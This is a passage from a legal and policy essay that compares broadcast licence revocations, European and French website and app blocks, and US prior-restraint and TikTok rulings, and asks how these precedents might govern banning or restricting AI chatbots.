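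CGTN had also broken content rules. Ofcom's *Notice of Sanction* (2021) imposed a £125,000 fine for breaches of impartiality, and a second notice imposed a £100,000 fine for breaches of fairness and privacy. Ofcom published both in March 2021, a month after the channel lost its licence.

Warnings and fines depend on the rule on control because they go to the licence holder. If a distributor in London pays the fine while someone in Beijing chooses the programmes, the fine may change nothing. Ofcom has also revoked licences for lack of control in less political circumstances. Its *Notice of Revocation of Licences ARY Network Limited in liquidation* concerns a company that no longer controlled any of its six licensed services.

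### RT: a licence holder that could not comply

RT, a Russian state-funded news channel, lost its British licences on 18 March 2022, about three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. This time the right company held the licences, but Ofcom decided that it was not "fit and proper" to hold them. British law requires Ofcom to revoke a licence once it is no longer satisfied that the holder is fit and proper. Ofcom sets a high threshold for revoking a licence because doing so silences the broadcaster entirely.

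Ofcom's *Notice of a Decision under Section 3(3) of the Broadcasting Act 1990* (2022) lists 15 breaches by RT's licence holder between 2012 and 2017, two of which concerned only the amount of advertising. Seven more breaches in 2018, all on impartiality, led to a £200,000 fine. RT then went almost four years without a breach. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Ofcom opened 29 investigations into programmes broadcast over four days, and it had not finished any of them when it revoked the licences.

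Ofcom's main argument was that RT was likely to break its impartiality rules again. A new Russian law threatened up to 15 years in prison for spreading what the state considered false information about its armed forces, and officials reportedly regarded the word "war" as false. Ofcom thought it appeared impossible for a Russian state-funded broadcaster to obey that law and also report the war impartially. RT's earlier breaches supported this prediction because they suggested that the channel had particular trouble covering Russian foreign policy impartially.

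This reasoning explains why RT lost its licence despite four clean years. A good record is useful evidence only if the conditions that produced it still hold, and for RT they had changed within days. Another warning or fine would also have been pointless if RT could not legally do what Ofcom asked.

The procedure was very fast. Ofcom gave RT two days to respond, extended that to a week, and offered a hearing. RT said this was not enough time to prepare and declined to take part. The need for urgency is debatable, because EU sanctions had already taken the channel off British screens on 2 March. Ofcom answered that RT could have returned at any time while it held the licences. Ofcom later found breaches in all 29 investigations, but it could not have known that in March.

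RT called Ofcom "a tool of the government", according to the BBC's *Russia Today*, although Ofcom had deliberately avoided a rule that would have closed many state broadcasters. Ofcom wrote that a foreign government's bad conduct should not always decide whether a broadcaster keeps its licence, because British viewers would lose too many channels if it did.

| | Press TV, 2012 | CGTN, 2021 | RT, 2022 |
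|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Licence holder lacked control | Licence holder lacked control | Licence holder not fit and proper |
| Why no transfer or repair | No reply to Ofcom's offer | Company in control was disqualified | Russian law made compliance seem impossible |
| Part played by past breaches | None in the legal ground | None in the legal ground | Supporting evidence |
| Time to respond or comply | About two months | Ten months | One week |

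### The EU's ban on RT and Sputnik

On 1 March 2022 the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet, banned the broadcasting of several RT channels and Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, throughout the EU. The ban, which also took RT off British screens, covered all the outlets' content and extended to cable, satellite and the internet.

The Council argued that Russia was using these outlets for propaganda in support of the invasion, and that this threatened public order and security in the EU. RT France went to court within a week. According to the media law blog Inforrm (2022), it mainly argued that the Council had no power to impose such a ban and had violated the channel's freedom of expression and right to defend itself. The president of the EU's General Court refused urgent relief on 30 March.

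The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) rejected RT France's whole case on 27 July. The court accepted that the channel's broadcasts had supported Russia's account of the invasion. It also considered narrower measures, including a ban on certain content and a duty to show a banner or warning on screen, and held that they would not have worked as well. That is plausible for a 24-hour news channel, because someone would have to check live programmes as they went out, and viewers may soon stop noticing a banner.

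The court also gave weight to the ban being temporary and reversible. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-125/22* (2022), a press release, gives the ban's original end date as 31 July 2022, four days after the ruling. But the Council had also said that the ban should continue until Russia ended its aggression and stopped its propaganda against the EU, so RT France could not have met the conditions just by changing its own programmes.

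Elvinger Hoss' *EU General Court confirms certain sanctions in the context of Ukrainian crisis* (2022) notes that the Council extended the ban. The Council also added more Russian channels. The ban was still in force in 2025, when the General Court ruled on another challenge in *A2B Connect and Others v Council* (2025). For a news channel, a temporary ban that lasts three years is close to permanent. RT France announced an appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, but it went into liquidation in 2023, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the case.

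The most serious criticism of the ban is that the Council, a political body, imposed it without a media regulator's finding that RT France had broken a broadcasting rule, and without hearing the channel first. In the Moldovan case, by contrast, the European Court of Human Rights had relied heavily on the regulator's independence and on NIT's chance to speak at the meeting.

The General Court answered that the Council was using its foreign policy powers, which do not depend on what national regulators may do. Regulators in 27 countries could not have acted at once and in the same way. The court also held that the Council did not have to hear RT France in advance, given the extreme urgency.

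This is a reasonable defence of a sanction against a country at war. It is much weaker as a model for ordinary misconduct, because a regulator usually has time to investigate and the company has time to reply. The urgency also faded, and by the second or third extension the Council could have waited for regulators' findings.

### Three breaches in twelve months

The European Union's *Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2010) normally allows a channel based in one EU country to broadcast to all the others. Article 3 lets a receiving country restrict the channel temporarily for a manifest, serious and grave breach, but only if there have been earlier breaches.

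| Type of breach | Earlier occasions needed in the previous 12 months |
|---|---|
| Inciting violence or hatred, harming minors, or endangering public health | At least two |
| Public provocation to terrorism, or endangering public security | At least one |

The receiving country must also notify the broadcaster, its home country and the Commission in writing, and let the broadcaster defend itself. For the first type of breach, it must then allow a month for settlement talks. The Commission decides whether the restriction complies with EU law.

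If a channel incites hatred on 10 January, 5 June and 20 December, another country can act, because all three broadcasts fall within twelve months. If the third broadcast comes on 15 January the following year instead, the first no longer counts and the country has to wait. A fixed period makes the rule predictable, but it also lets a careful offender space out its breaches. Moldova's Code set no such period, so its regulator could look at the whole three years.

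The Directive makes an exception for urgent cases of the second type. A country can act within a month of the alleged breach, without an earlier breach or advance notice. It must tell the Commission as soon as possible, and the Commission can require it to stop. This exception is sensible, because a country should not have to wait for a second call to commit a terrorist attack before it acts. The exception does not cover hatred or harm to minors, however serious the first broadcast is.

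### Applying broadcasting rules to AI providers

A chatbot provider usually has no licence to lose, unlike a television channel or a driverless-car company in California. But a regulator can set out a series of increasingly severe measures without a licensing system, and regulators have collectively used most of these measures on chatbots already.

| Broadcasting | Closest equivalent for a chatbot | Example |
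|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice to fix a fault | Malaysia's two notices to X |
| Correction | Order to change a safeguard by a deadline | Italy's 30-day order to Replika's maker |
| Fine | Fine | Italy's €5 million fine for the same company |
| Advertising ban | Stop on new users | South Korea's halt to DeepSeek downloads |
| Suspension | Temporary block | Malaysia's 12-day block of Grok |
| Revocation | Ban with no end date | Italy's order against DeepSeek |

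No regulator has yet taken one AI provider through all these steps for the same fault. So no AI case has a record like NIT's, and a court reviewing a permanent ban would have much less evidence to consider.

A chatbot also has no editor who chooses its replies, but the British test of general control does not require control over each programme. A company that trains a model, writes its system prompt and sets its filters has similar control over what the chatbot produces. A business that only resells access to someone else's model is more like Star China Media, because it can pass on a complaint but cannot retrain the model. The developer of a downloadable model does not have general control over copies already in use.

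It is harder to decide whether a chatbot is still the same system after an update. NIT's record made sense because the same company kept making the same kind of bulletin. A chatbot may run on a different model from one month to the next, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o's behaviour with one update and undid the change within days. If each new version cleared the record, a provider could erase its past faults by releasing an update, but if old faults counted forever, it would gain nothing by fixing them. It is probably better to keep the record against the provider and ask, as the court did about NIT, whether the same kind of fault returned after someone had told the company about it.

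Judging a company's fitness avoids the problem of counting breaches, and it suits some AI cases well. The way Cruise and the companies behind DeepSeek dealt with regulators was good reason to doubt that a narrower order would work, even without a long list of breaches.

But fitness is also the easiest ground to abuse, because it rests on a prediction about the company. A government could call a provider unfit because it dislikes the provider's politics. Ofcom, which is independent of ministers, offered RT a hearing and published detailed reasons. The US Commerce Department's confidential letter on Fable 5 came with few such protections. A fitness test for AI providers would need safeguards much closer to Ofcom's.

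The European Court of Human Rights also thought it particularly important that NIT could keep publishing on its website and YouTube, although NIT said it never regained its old audience or income there. An AI provider is in a similar position if a regulator closes one app but leaves its other products running. The NIT ruling gives much less support for withdrawing the model, because nothing built on it could continue.

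## European courts on blocking whole websites and apps

When a government blocks a website or an app, many of the people it cuts off had nothing to do with the unlawful material, whereas NIT lost its licence because of its own news bulletins. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled against Turkey and Russia over such blocks. The EU's Court of Justice and France's highest administrative court have set out conditions for blocking a whole service.

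In freedom of expression cases, the European Court of Human Rights first asks whether a restriction has a proper basis in law, then whether it has a legitimate aim and is necessary. If a block lacks a proper legal basis, the court usually does not consider the other questions. It has therefore ruled against several blocks without deciding how much unlawful content would justify one.

### Google Sites and YouTube in Turkey

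Ahmet Yıldırım published academic work on a website built with Google Sites, a service that hosts other people's websites. On 23 June 2009 a Turkish court ordered a block on a different Google Sites page, whose owner was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The telecoms authority told the court that it could block that page only by blocking all of Google Sites, and the court ordered this the next day. Yıldırım asked the court to block just the page's web address, but the court refused on the authority's advice. In April 2012 Yıldırım still could not reach his site, although the case against the other owner had ended a year earlier.

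In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for Yıldırım. Turkish law let courts block a publication suspected of certain crimes. Nobody suspected Google Sites as a whole, and the law did not provide for blocking an entire domain. The Turkish judges also had not checked whether a narrower block was possible or considered how much lawful material people would lose access to.

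The Strasbourg court did not decide whether the telecoms authority was right that it had no technical means of blocking only that page. The authority may well have been right, because Turkey later said it had no system for blocking single pages on foreign sites. But the authority could have asked Google to remove the page, and there was no sign that anyone had done so.

Turkey had a better argument in *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), because it had already tried something narrower. The government said that its courts had issued 34 earlier blocking orders over illegal content on YouTube, and that the telecoms authority had then asked for the material to be removed. An order of 5 May 2008 concerned ten videos that allegedly insulted Atatürk. Six became unavailable, but YouTube kept hosting the other four, so the authority blocked the whole site until 30 October 2010.

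Three law academics who used YouTube in their work challenged the block. They argued that by May 2010 nobody in Turkey could watch any of the ten videos, so the block no longer had a purpose. A Turkish court answered that people in other countries could still watch them.

Turkey lost again for much the same reason. No statute had allowed its courts to block all of YouTube, so the Strasbourg court never considered whether 34 orders and a refusal to remove four videos might have made the block necessary. That is unfortunate because, of the website cases, this one came closest to NIT's long record.

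In March 2015 Turkey passed a law allowing whole-site blocking, which its statute had not previously authorised. An order should target the offending page or section, but it may cover the entire site if a narrower block is technically impossible or would not prevent the offence. The European Court of Human Rights could still rule against a block made under this law if it was unnecessary.

### Three kinds of overblocking in Russia

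On 23 June 2020 the court decided four cases against Russia. Voorhoof (2020), in *ECtHR*, sorts the blocks into collateral, excessive and wholesale.

*Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020) was the case on collateral blocking. Kharitonov ran a news site about electronic publishing. In December 2012 Russia's drug control agency decided to block a collection of folk stories about cannabis, which a US company hosted on the same server as Kharitonov's site. The two sites had different names but shared an IP address, the number computers use to find a server. Russia's telecoms regulator put that address on its blocking list, which also blocked Kharitonov's site for about three months.

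Blocking the other site by its domain name, rather than by the IP address the two sites shared, would have left Kharitonov's site accessible. The regulator could have used a common lookup tool to see which sites shared the address, but the law did not require it to check. An organisation that intervened in the case counted about 6.5 million blocked internet resources in Russia in June 2017. It classed 97 per cent of them as collateral, or about 34 for each resource the authorities meant to block.

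*Bulgakov v. Russia* (2020) concerned the excessive blocking of a whole website over one e-book. Russia had classified the e-book, which was on Yevgeniy Bulgakov's site, as extremist. In 2012 a court ordered an internet provider to block the site's IP address, without telling Bulgakov. When he discovered the block in November 2013, he deleted the e-book at once and asked for the block to be lifted. One Moscow court agreed, but a higher court overruled it because the original order covered the site's address, not just the e-book's page, so deleting the e-book made no difference. Bulgakov compared the block to closing a courthouse's main entrance to keep people out of one hearing room.

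The European Court of Human Rights found no legal basis for blocking Bulgakov's whole website over one book, and even less for keeping it blocked after the book was gone. The narrower measure would have been to ask him to remove the book, which he did as soon as he learned of the problem.

*OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* (2020) concerned three news and opinion sites that often criticised the government and that Russia blocked entirely in March 2014. Prosecutors objected to a few items, such as articles sympathetic to arrested protesters, which they treated as calls to join illegal protests. Russian law required the regulator to identify the offending pages, but its notices named only the sites, so the owners could not remove the material or properly contest the decision. One site's staff replaced a picture they guessed was the problem and asked for access to be restored, but got no reply.

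Here the court considered more than the block's legal basis. It held that even if some pages were unlawful, blocking the whole site needs its own justification. Russia had offered none, so the court found that the block had no legitimate aim.

### The rules for a whole-site block

Together, the Turkish and Russian judgments yield a fairly strict set of rules.

- **Legal basis:** a law must clearly allow the authority to block a whole service. A power to block a page is not enough.
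- **Collateral blocking:** before it acts, the authority must assess how much lawful material people will lose and whether a less intrusive measure would work.
- **Notice:** the owner must learn which material is unlawful and, unless the matter is truly urgent, get a chance to remove it or object.
- **Review:** a court must weigh the competing interests as well as check that officials followed the procedure. Suing only the internet provider does not count as a fair hearing, because the provider knows little about the site and has no reason to defend it.
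- **Duration:** the block must end once the unlawful material is gone.

The rule on duration is the least developed. In a separate opinion in the Google Sites case, Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque proposed eleven minimum conditions for blocking laws, including a time limit on every order. He also wrote that an indiscriminate block that affects lawful content always fails the test. The opinion was not binding. In 2020 the court adopted a very similar sentence about indiscriminate blocks, but it did not adopt a general time limit.

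Most of these rules concern procedure, so a government could satisfy nearly all of them by passing a clear law, warning the site, naming the pages and going to court first, and still not know whether its block was justified. In the 2020 cases the court called whole-site blocking "an extreme measure" comparable to banning a newspaper or a television station. It also cited a declaration by international free speech experts that gives protecting children from sexual abuse as an example of when such a block might be necessary.

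### A website made mostly of unlawful copies

A block is easier to justify when nearly everything on a site is unlawful. Kino.to let people watch or download a wide range of films without the rights holders' permission. In May 2011 a court in Vienna ordered UPC Telekabel, a large Austrian internet provider, to block it. The site closed the next month after German police acted against its operators, but the case continued. Austria's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether such an order was compatible with fundamental rights.

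In *UPC Telekabel v Constantin Film* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed courts to order an internet provider to block a whole website, on two conditions. The block must not unnecessarily stop people from reaching lawful information. It must also prevent access to the unlawful copies, or at least make access difficult and seriously discourage people from trying. Internet users must be able to challenge the measures in court once they know what the provider has done.

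The Austrian court had asked about a site whose material was "exclusively or predominantly" there without permission. The Court of Justice did not repeat those words in its answer or set a minimum share, so it is unclear whether 60 per cent unlicensed material would be enough. The two courts' rulings are easy to reconcile in extreme cases. If 950 of a site's 1,000 films are unlicensed, blocking the site removes access to only 50 licensed films, whereas blocking YouTube over ten unlawful videos removes access to far more lawful material.

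An app sold for undressing people in photographs resembles kino.to, because blocking it would prevent hardly any lawful use. A general chatbot is usually more like YouTube. But the share of unlawful material is a much less stable measure for an AI system than for a website, because a chatbot's output depends heavily on what users request that week, whereas a website's owner chooses what to keep on it. Requests to Grok's account for sexualised images, for example, rose sharply at the end of December 2025.

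The ruling also helps answer the objection that people can get round a block. The Court of Justice accepted that a block may be imperfect, because copyright does not require absolute protection. A government could therefore defend a chatbot block even if some people reach the service through a VPN, provided the block seriously discourages most users.

### TikTok in New Caledonia

The French ruling is the closest to the AI cases, since it concerns an app that the government blocked in a hurry. In May 2024 riots broke out in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, over a plan to change who could vote in local elections. Several people died, armed groups fought in the streets, and prisoners mutinied. On 14 May the prime minister decided to block TikTok throughout the territory. The block took effect the next day and ended on 29 May, about two days after the state of emergency ended.

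France's emergency law allows the interior minister to block online services that incite or glorify terrorism, which was not the reason for this block. The prime minister relied instead on exceptional circumstances, a doctrine that French judges developed to let the government exceed its normal powers when those powers cannot deal with a crisis. In its ruling of 1 April 2025, the Conseil d'État (2025), France's highest administrative court, accepted that this doctrine could support blocking a whole app, on these conditions:

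1. The block is indispensable in the exceptional circumstances.
2. No technical measure that restricts people's rights less is immediately available.
3. The block is temporary and lasts no longer than the authorities need to find such a measure and put it in place.

The prime minister had a good case on the first two conditions. People were using TikTok to call for violence, and its recommendation algorithms spread those calls very quickly. The court agreed that the government could lawfully have blocked the app temporarily while it looked, if necessary with TikTok's help, for an alternative such as blocking some of the app's features.

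But the prime minister had ordered a total block for as long as the unrest lasted, even if a narrower measure became possible. The court therefore held that the block was disproportionate and annulled it.

The third condition usefully adds to the Strasbourg rules. Under it, a whole-service block is a way to gain time for a narrower measure, and the government has to keep looking for one. Malaysia's order against Grok, which was to last until effective safeguards were in place, came fairly close to this. Under the New Caledonia order, the government could have kept TikTok offline even if the company had offered on the first evening to switch off recommendations.

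The ruling did little for TikTok's users because it came ten months after the block had ended. Some of the block's opponents had asked for an urgent suspension in May 2024. In *TikTok in New Caledonia*, the Conseil d'État explains that its urgent applications judge refused because these opponents had not shown that the block had immediate, concrete consequences for them. A government can therefore impose an unlawful two-week block and achieve its aim before a court rules against it.

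It is also uncertain whether the European Court of Human Rights would accept the legal basis. The Conseil d'État held that the doctrine was well enough established for people to foresee its use. But in the Google Sites case the European Court had asked for precise and specific rules on preventive blocks, which a general doctrine about emergencies hardly provides.

### Can the rules apply to a chatbot?

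As of early December 2026, no European court appears to have ruled on whether a government may block a whole chatbot. The Court of Rome ruled only on OpenAI's fine, and the Ankara court blocked only individual Grok posts.

A court would probably treat blocking a whole AI system as an interference with freedom of expression. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the public's right to receive information as well as the right to publish it, so a user could complain without proving that a chatbot's replies are anyone's speech. *Engels v. Russia* (2020) concerned a Russian court's ban on a web page about tools for bypassing internet filters. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that information technologies are content-neutral, and compared the ban to restricting printers and photocopiers because someone might use them to copy extremist material.

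A chatbot's provider could use the photocopier comparison, but it fits imperfectly because a chatbot composes text rather than copying it, and its provider can train it to refuse. The comparison works better for the users, most of whom use the chatbot for something lawful.

### Unlawful outputs that nobody can list in advance

The Strasbourg rules on notice and duration rely on someone being able to point to the unlawful material. A web page exists before the order, has an address and stays gone once its owner deletes it, whereas a chatbot produces unlawful replies only when someone asks for them. If a provider deletes 500 unlawful images listed by a regulator, users can make another 500 overnight.

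A government could argue that the case for narrower blocking is weaker for chatbots. Yıldırım and Bulgakov won partly because the authorities could conceivably have acted against a single page or file instead. If nobody can list a chatbot's unlawful replies, that option isn't available, and banning the whole system comes closer to being the least restrictive measure that works. It is also harder to confirm that a chatbot has been fixed than that a page has been removed, because even a thousand safe replies don't prove that the next one will be safe.

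The counterargument is that regulators can still use a narrower measure by targeting features and filters instead of individual items. Nobody can list every image that a chatbot might make, but a regulator can name the feature that edits photographs of real people and require the provider to switch it off. It can also describe a category of output and test how often the system produces it. The EU's nudification ban already includes a similar test of whether the prohibited images are a reproducible outcome. In the TikTok case, too, the Conseil d'État suggested blocking features instead of listing violent videos one by one.

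A filter on an AI system's outputs has an advantage over removing web pages, because it can act before anyone sees the material. YouTube posed a milder form of the problem that AI systems pose, since a court cannot list videos that people have not yet uploaded.

The counterargument is stronger, at least when the provider cooperates. Outputs are hard to list, but that rules out only one kind of narrow measure, and not the most promising kind for a chatbot. If the provider refuses to act, as the company behind DeepSeek did in Italy, the government may have no option between a fine and a block. As with the Grok blocks, much would depend on what the government had asked for first.

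The rules on notice and duration would then require a different kind of order. The chatbot in this invented example can alter photographs to make people appear undressed.

| | Order about a website | Order about a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What the notice identifies | The addresses of the unlawful pages | The editing feature, with sample prompts that produce the images |
| What the company can do | Delete the pages | Switch off the feature or improve the filter |
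| Lawful uses to assess | The other pages and any sites at the same address | Text chat, ordinary image editing and products built on the same model |
| When the block ends | The pages are gone | At most 5 of 1,000 new test prompts succeed |

The last row matters most because a regulator that demanded that no unlawful image ever appear could keep the block forever, since testers can nearly always find one more prompt that works. Like Bulgakov, the provider would be unable to get its service back after fixing the fault. A fixed pass mark avoids this. The UPC Telekabel ruling offers some support for tolerating a few failures, since it did not require a complete end to infringement. But that case was about copyright, and a failure rate of five in 1,000 might be tolerable for pictures of adults in revealing clothes but not for instructions for making a weapon.

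Filters also have legal limits. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an order that would have made a Belgian internet provider filter all its customers' communications indefinitely and at its own expense. A chatbot's provider could argue that an order to scan every conversation is similar. That argument seems weaker than the internet provider's, because the chatbot's provider would be checking what its own system produces, not messages between other people. It becomes stronger if the filter has to analyse months of private chats for signs of emotional dependence.

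### Shared models and users who want to sue

Kharitonov's site was blocked because it shared an address with another site. A homework tutor built on a general-purpose model could be shut down in the same way if an authority withdrew the model because of another company's undressing app. The 2020 rulings suggest that the authority should at least find out which other products use the model before it acts.

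The two situations differ, however, because Kharitonov's site shared only an IP address with the cannabis stories, while the tutor and the undressing app use the same trained model and may share its dangerous abilities. The tutor is in much the same position as Kharitonov's site if its own filter reliably blocks such images, but the case for treating it as a bystander is much weaker if a universal jailbreak works on both products.

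Users may find it harder to bring a case. The Strasbourg court accepted the complaint about YouTube because the three academics actively used the site, published work there and had no equivalent. A year earlier it had rejected a complaint from a user of two blocked music-streaming sites, partly because he could easily find music elsewhere. Someone who uses a blocked chatbot for recipes can switch to another the same day, so a court might dismiss the complaint without considering whether the block was justified. A researcher whose work depends on one model would have a better chance, and someone whose AI companion exists in only one app might too.

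## American courts on closing a publisher, an app or a chatbot

American courts rarely stop a publisher's next issue because of its past unlawful articles. The US Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in a 1931 newspaper case, although the European Court of Human Rights later let Moldova take the channel NIT off the air largely because of its record. American courts more readily close a business for conduct other than speech, such as prostitution on its premises. They could treat a chatbot like a publisher or like a business closed for its conduct, and no appeals court appears to have decided which applies.

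The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, orders that forbid speech before a court has judged that particular speech unlawful. They would rather let people publish first, then make those who break the law pay damages or face prosecution. A prior restraint is often an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it.

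### A newspaper and a cinema

In 1927 Jay Near and Howard Guilford published the Saturday Press, a Minneapolis weekly that accused the police, in viciously anti-Semitic terms, of conniving with Jewish gangsters. A 1925 Minnesota law let courts suppress a periodical that regularly carried malicious, scandalous and defamatory material as a public nuisance, meaning an activity that harms the community at large. A court stopped the paper after nine issues and later made the order permanent.

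The Supreme Court struck down the law five to four in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes called the procedure "of the essence of censorship", as quoted in Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota*. A publisher could avoid an order by proving that its charges were true and its motives good. Hughes thought this did not save the law, because a legislature could then make any newspaper prove the same thing at any time. Officials who faced false accusations could sue for libel instead. The Court allowed exceptions for material such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime, obscenity and incitement to violence.

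Justice Pierce Butler objected in dissent that the old English restraints came from a licenser who alone decided what could go to print, whereas Minnesota acted through a court. The objection has some force, and the Minnesota law required a habit of defamation, much as Moldova's Code required a recurrent violation. But the order covered future articles, so Near would have had to guess whether a judge would call the next one scandalous, and a wrong guess could bring punishment for contempt of court. An editor in his position would probably print less about corrupt officials, including true things. Some of the paper's stories exposed crimes that led to a gangster's conviction.

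Texas similarly used a public nuisance law to stop cinemas that had shown obscene films from showing others that no court had yet judged. The First Amendment does not protect obscene films, so the state could prosecute a cinema for showing one, but the Supreme Court held this use of the nuisance law unconstitutional in 1980. Vile, in *Vance v. Universal Amusement Co., Inc. (1980)*, quotes the Court's view that the burden of justifying an injunction against a future showing is "even heavier" than that of justifying a criminal penalty for a past one. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that the injunction was not a prior restraint and that the contempt procedure gave cinemas enough protection.

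If a cinema has shown ten obscene films, Texas can prosecute the owner ten times, and the owner's record may make each punishment heavier, but the state can't ban an eleventh film unseen.

Many lower courts now accept a narrower order that works much like an output filter. After a trial, these courts may forbid a defendant to repeat a specific statement they have found false and defamatory.

Broadcasters have less protection than newspapers. In 1932 a federal appeals court let regulators refuse to renew the licence of a Los Angeles radio station whose preacher, Robert Shuler, had attacked judges, Catholics and Jews on air. The court reasoned that Shuler could still say the same things elsewhere but had no right to a radio frequency. A chatbot does not use a scarce frequency, so its provider could argue for at least as much protection as a newspaper gets.

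### A bookshop and a pornography business

In the autumn of 1982, an undercover deputy sheriff visited an adult bookshop in Kenmore, New York, and saw customers performing sexual acts in view of the proprietor. At least four times, men offered the deputy sex for money. State law required a building used for prostitution or lewdness to close for a year. New York's highest court blocked the closure because an order against the sexual activity alone could have solved the problem.

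In *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. It held that the state did not have to choose the least restrictive remedy, because the conduct had nothing to do with books. Chief Justice Warren Burger compared the closure to a penalty for breaking fire regulations, which a bookseller has to obey like anyone else. The Court also distinguished the Saturday Press case, because the owners could sell the same books at another address and the closure did not depend on any judgement about what they sold.

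The First Amendment still applies if the state punishes expressive conduct, such as burning a draft card in protest, or if a law singles out people engaged in expression, as a tax on newsprint and ink did. The bookshop's owners might also have had a claim if they had shown that the district attorney used the law as a pretext to suppress books.

Justice Harry Blackmun's dissent, reproduced in the University of Virginia's *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc*, begins with bookshops' role in free expression. Blackmun thought the police could have arrested the customers instead of closing the shop. New York's highest court then reheard the case and protected the shop under the state constitution, which it read as requiring a narrower remedy. State law can therefore forbid a closure that the First Amendment allows.

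*Alexander v. United States* (1993) involved a punishment for speech itself. Ferris Alexander owned more than a dozen shops and cinemas that dealt in pornography. A jury convicted him of obscenity and racketeering based on seven obscene magazines and videotapes. The trial court sentenced him to six years in prison, fined him $100,000 and ordered him to forfeit his business and almost $9 million. The government destroyed the stock, although no court had found most of it obscene.

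The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment allowed the forfeiture because it was a punishment after a full criminal trial and Alexander could open another shop the next day with other money. But the Court sent the case back for a ruling on whether the forfeiture was an excessive fine.

| Case | Reason for the action | What the state did | Result under the First Amendment |
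|---|---|---|---|
| *Near*, 1931 | Defamatory articles | Barred future issues of the same kind | Unconstitutional |
| *Vance*, 1980 | Obscene films | Barred films that no court had judged | Unconstitutional |
| *Arcara*, 1986 | Sexual activity in a shop | Sought to close the building for a year | Allowed |
| *Alexander*, 1993 | Convictions for selling obscene material | Took the business and its earnings | Allowed |

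A state may therefore close a business for conduct unrelated to speech, or confiscate it as punishment after a trial for unlawful speech, but it generally may not forbid future speech because earlier speech was unlawful. This distinction can look artificial to a customer, who loses the same lawful books whether the state calls the measure a restraint or a punishment, but it makes more sense for the owner, who could start again after *Arcara* or *Alexander* without asking a judge what was safe to sell.

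That freedom to start again also limits the support the two cases give to a whole-system ban. A bookseller can move to the next street, but a company under a court order to stop offering a model can't lawfully offer it at another web address.

### TikTok and the collection of data

Before 2025, American courts blocked two attempts to ban Chinese-owned apps. In September 2020 a federal judge in California stopped a federal ban on WeChat, a messaging app that many Chinese Americans relied on. The judge saw little evidence that a complete ban was needed and pointed to narrower options, such as keeping the app off government devices. In November 2023 another federal judge stopped Montana's ban on TikTok, partly because it probably restricted more speech than necessary and because foreign policy belongs to the federal government.

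Congress passed a more carefully designed law in April 2024. It gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, 270 days to sell the app's American business. If ByteDance did not sell, app stores and hosting companies could no longer distribute or maintain TikTok in the United States, and faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user if they did. The law did not punish anyone for using the app. The government mainly argued that China could force ByteDance to hand over data about some 170 million American users, and that China might use the data to track federal employees or blackmail people.

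The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. American courts examine some types of restriction on speech more closely than others. Under strict scrutiny, which usually applies when a law targets what people say, the government must show that the law is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to pass, requiring that a law serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

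The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the concern about data collection had nothing to do with the views in TikTok's videos. The law regulated who owned the app, so the Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. The government had also argued that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw, but the Court concluded that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the outcome and welcomed the decision not to rely on the manipulation argument, but he doubted that intermediate scrutiny was the right test.

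TikTok proposed several narrower measures, including a warning to users, a ban on sharing sensitive data with China, and a security agreement that would have put American data under outside supervision. The Court answered that under intermediate scrutiny the government does not have to choose the least restrictive option. It only had to show that the data would be less well protected without the law. Officials had negotiated with ByteDance for years and doubted they could detect a breach of the proposed agreement.

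This is much easier for a government to meet than the third step of the European proportionality test. But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and rested on TikTok's size, the sensitivity of its data and China's power over its owner. It also gave weight to the judgement of Congress, which had passed a public law that the company could satisfy by selling the app. A court would have had less reason to defer to the Commerce Department's confidential letter on Claude Fable 5.

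The ban hardly happened. TikTok shut down in the United States on the evening of 18 January 2025 and returned about half a day later, after President-elect Donald Trump promised more time. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until 13 February. The law allowed a single extension of 90 days, but Trump repeatedly ordered officials not to enforce it. In January 2026 a new company with mainly American investors took over, and ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent. The threat of a ban eventually changed who controlled the app, but if the government was right about the danger, Americans' data stayed exposed for the year in between.

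### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

All these cases concern people or companies that choose what to publish. A chatbot's provider doesn't write the replies or read them before users do, and the model that composes them has no constitutional rights.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a character on Character.AI. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. On 21 May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss most of the claims and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

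Conway left the speech question open for later in the case, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas in its replies. That distinction may prove more useful than a general answer about speech, because a court can order an age check without deciding what a chatbot may say.

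Legal scholars were divided before the ruling. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment protects most output, mainly because people have a right to receive information and to use AI to create their own speech. Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that a company that builds a model able to say almost anything has not tried to say any particular thing.

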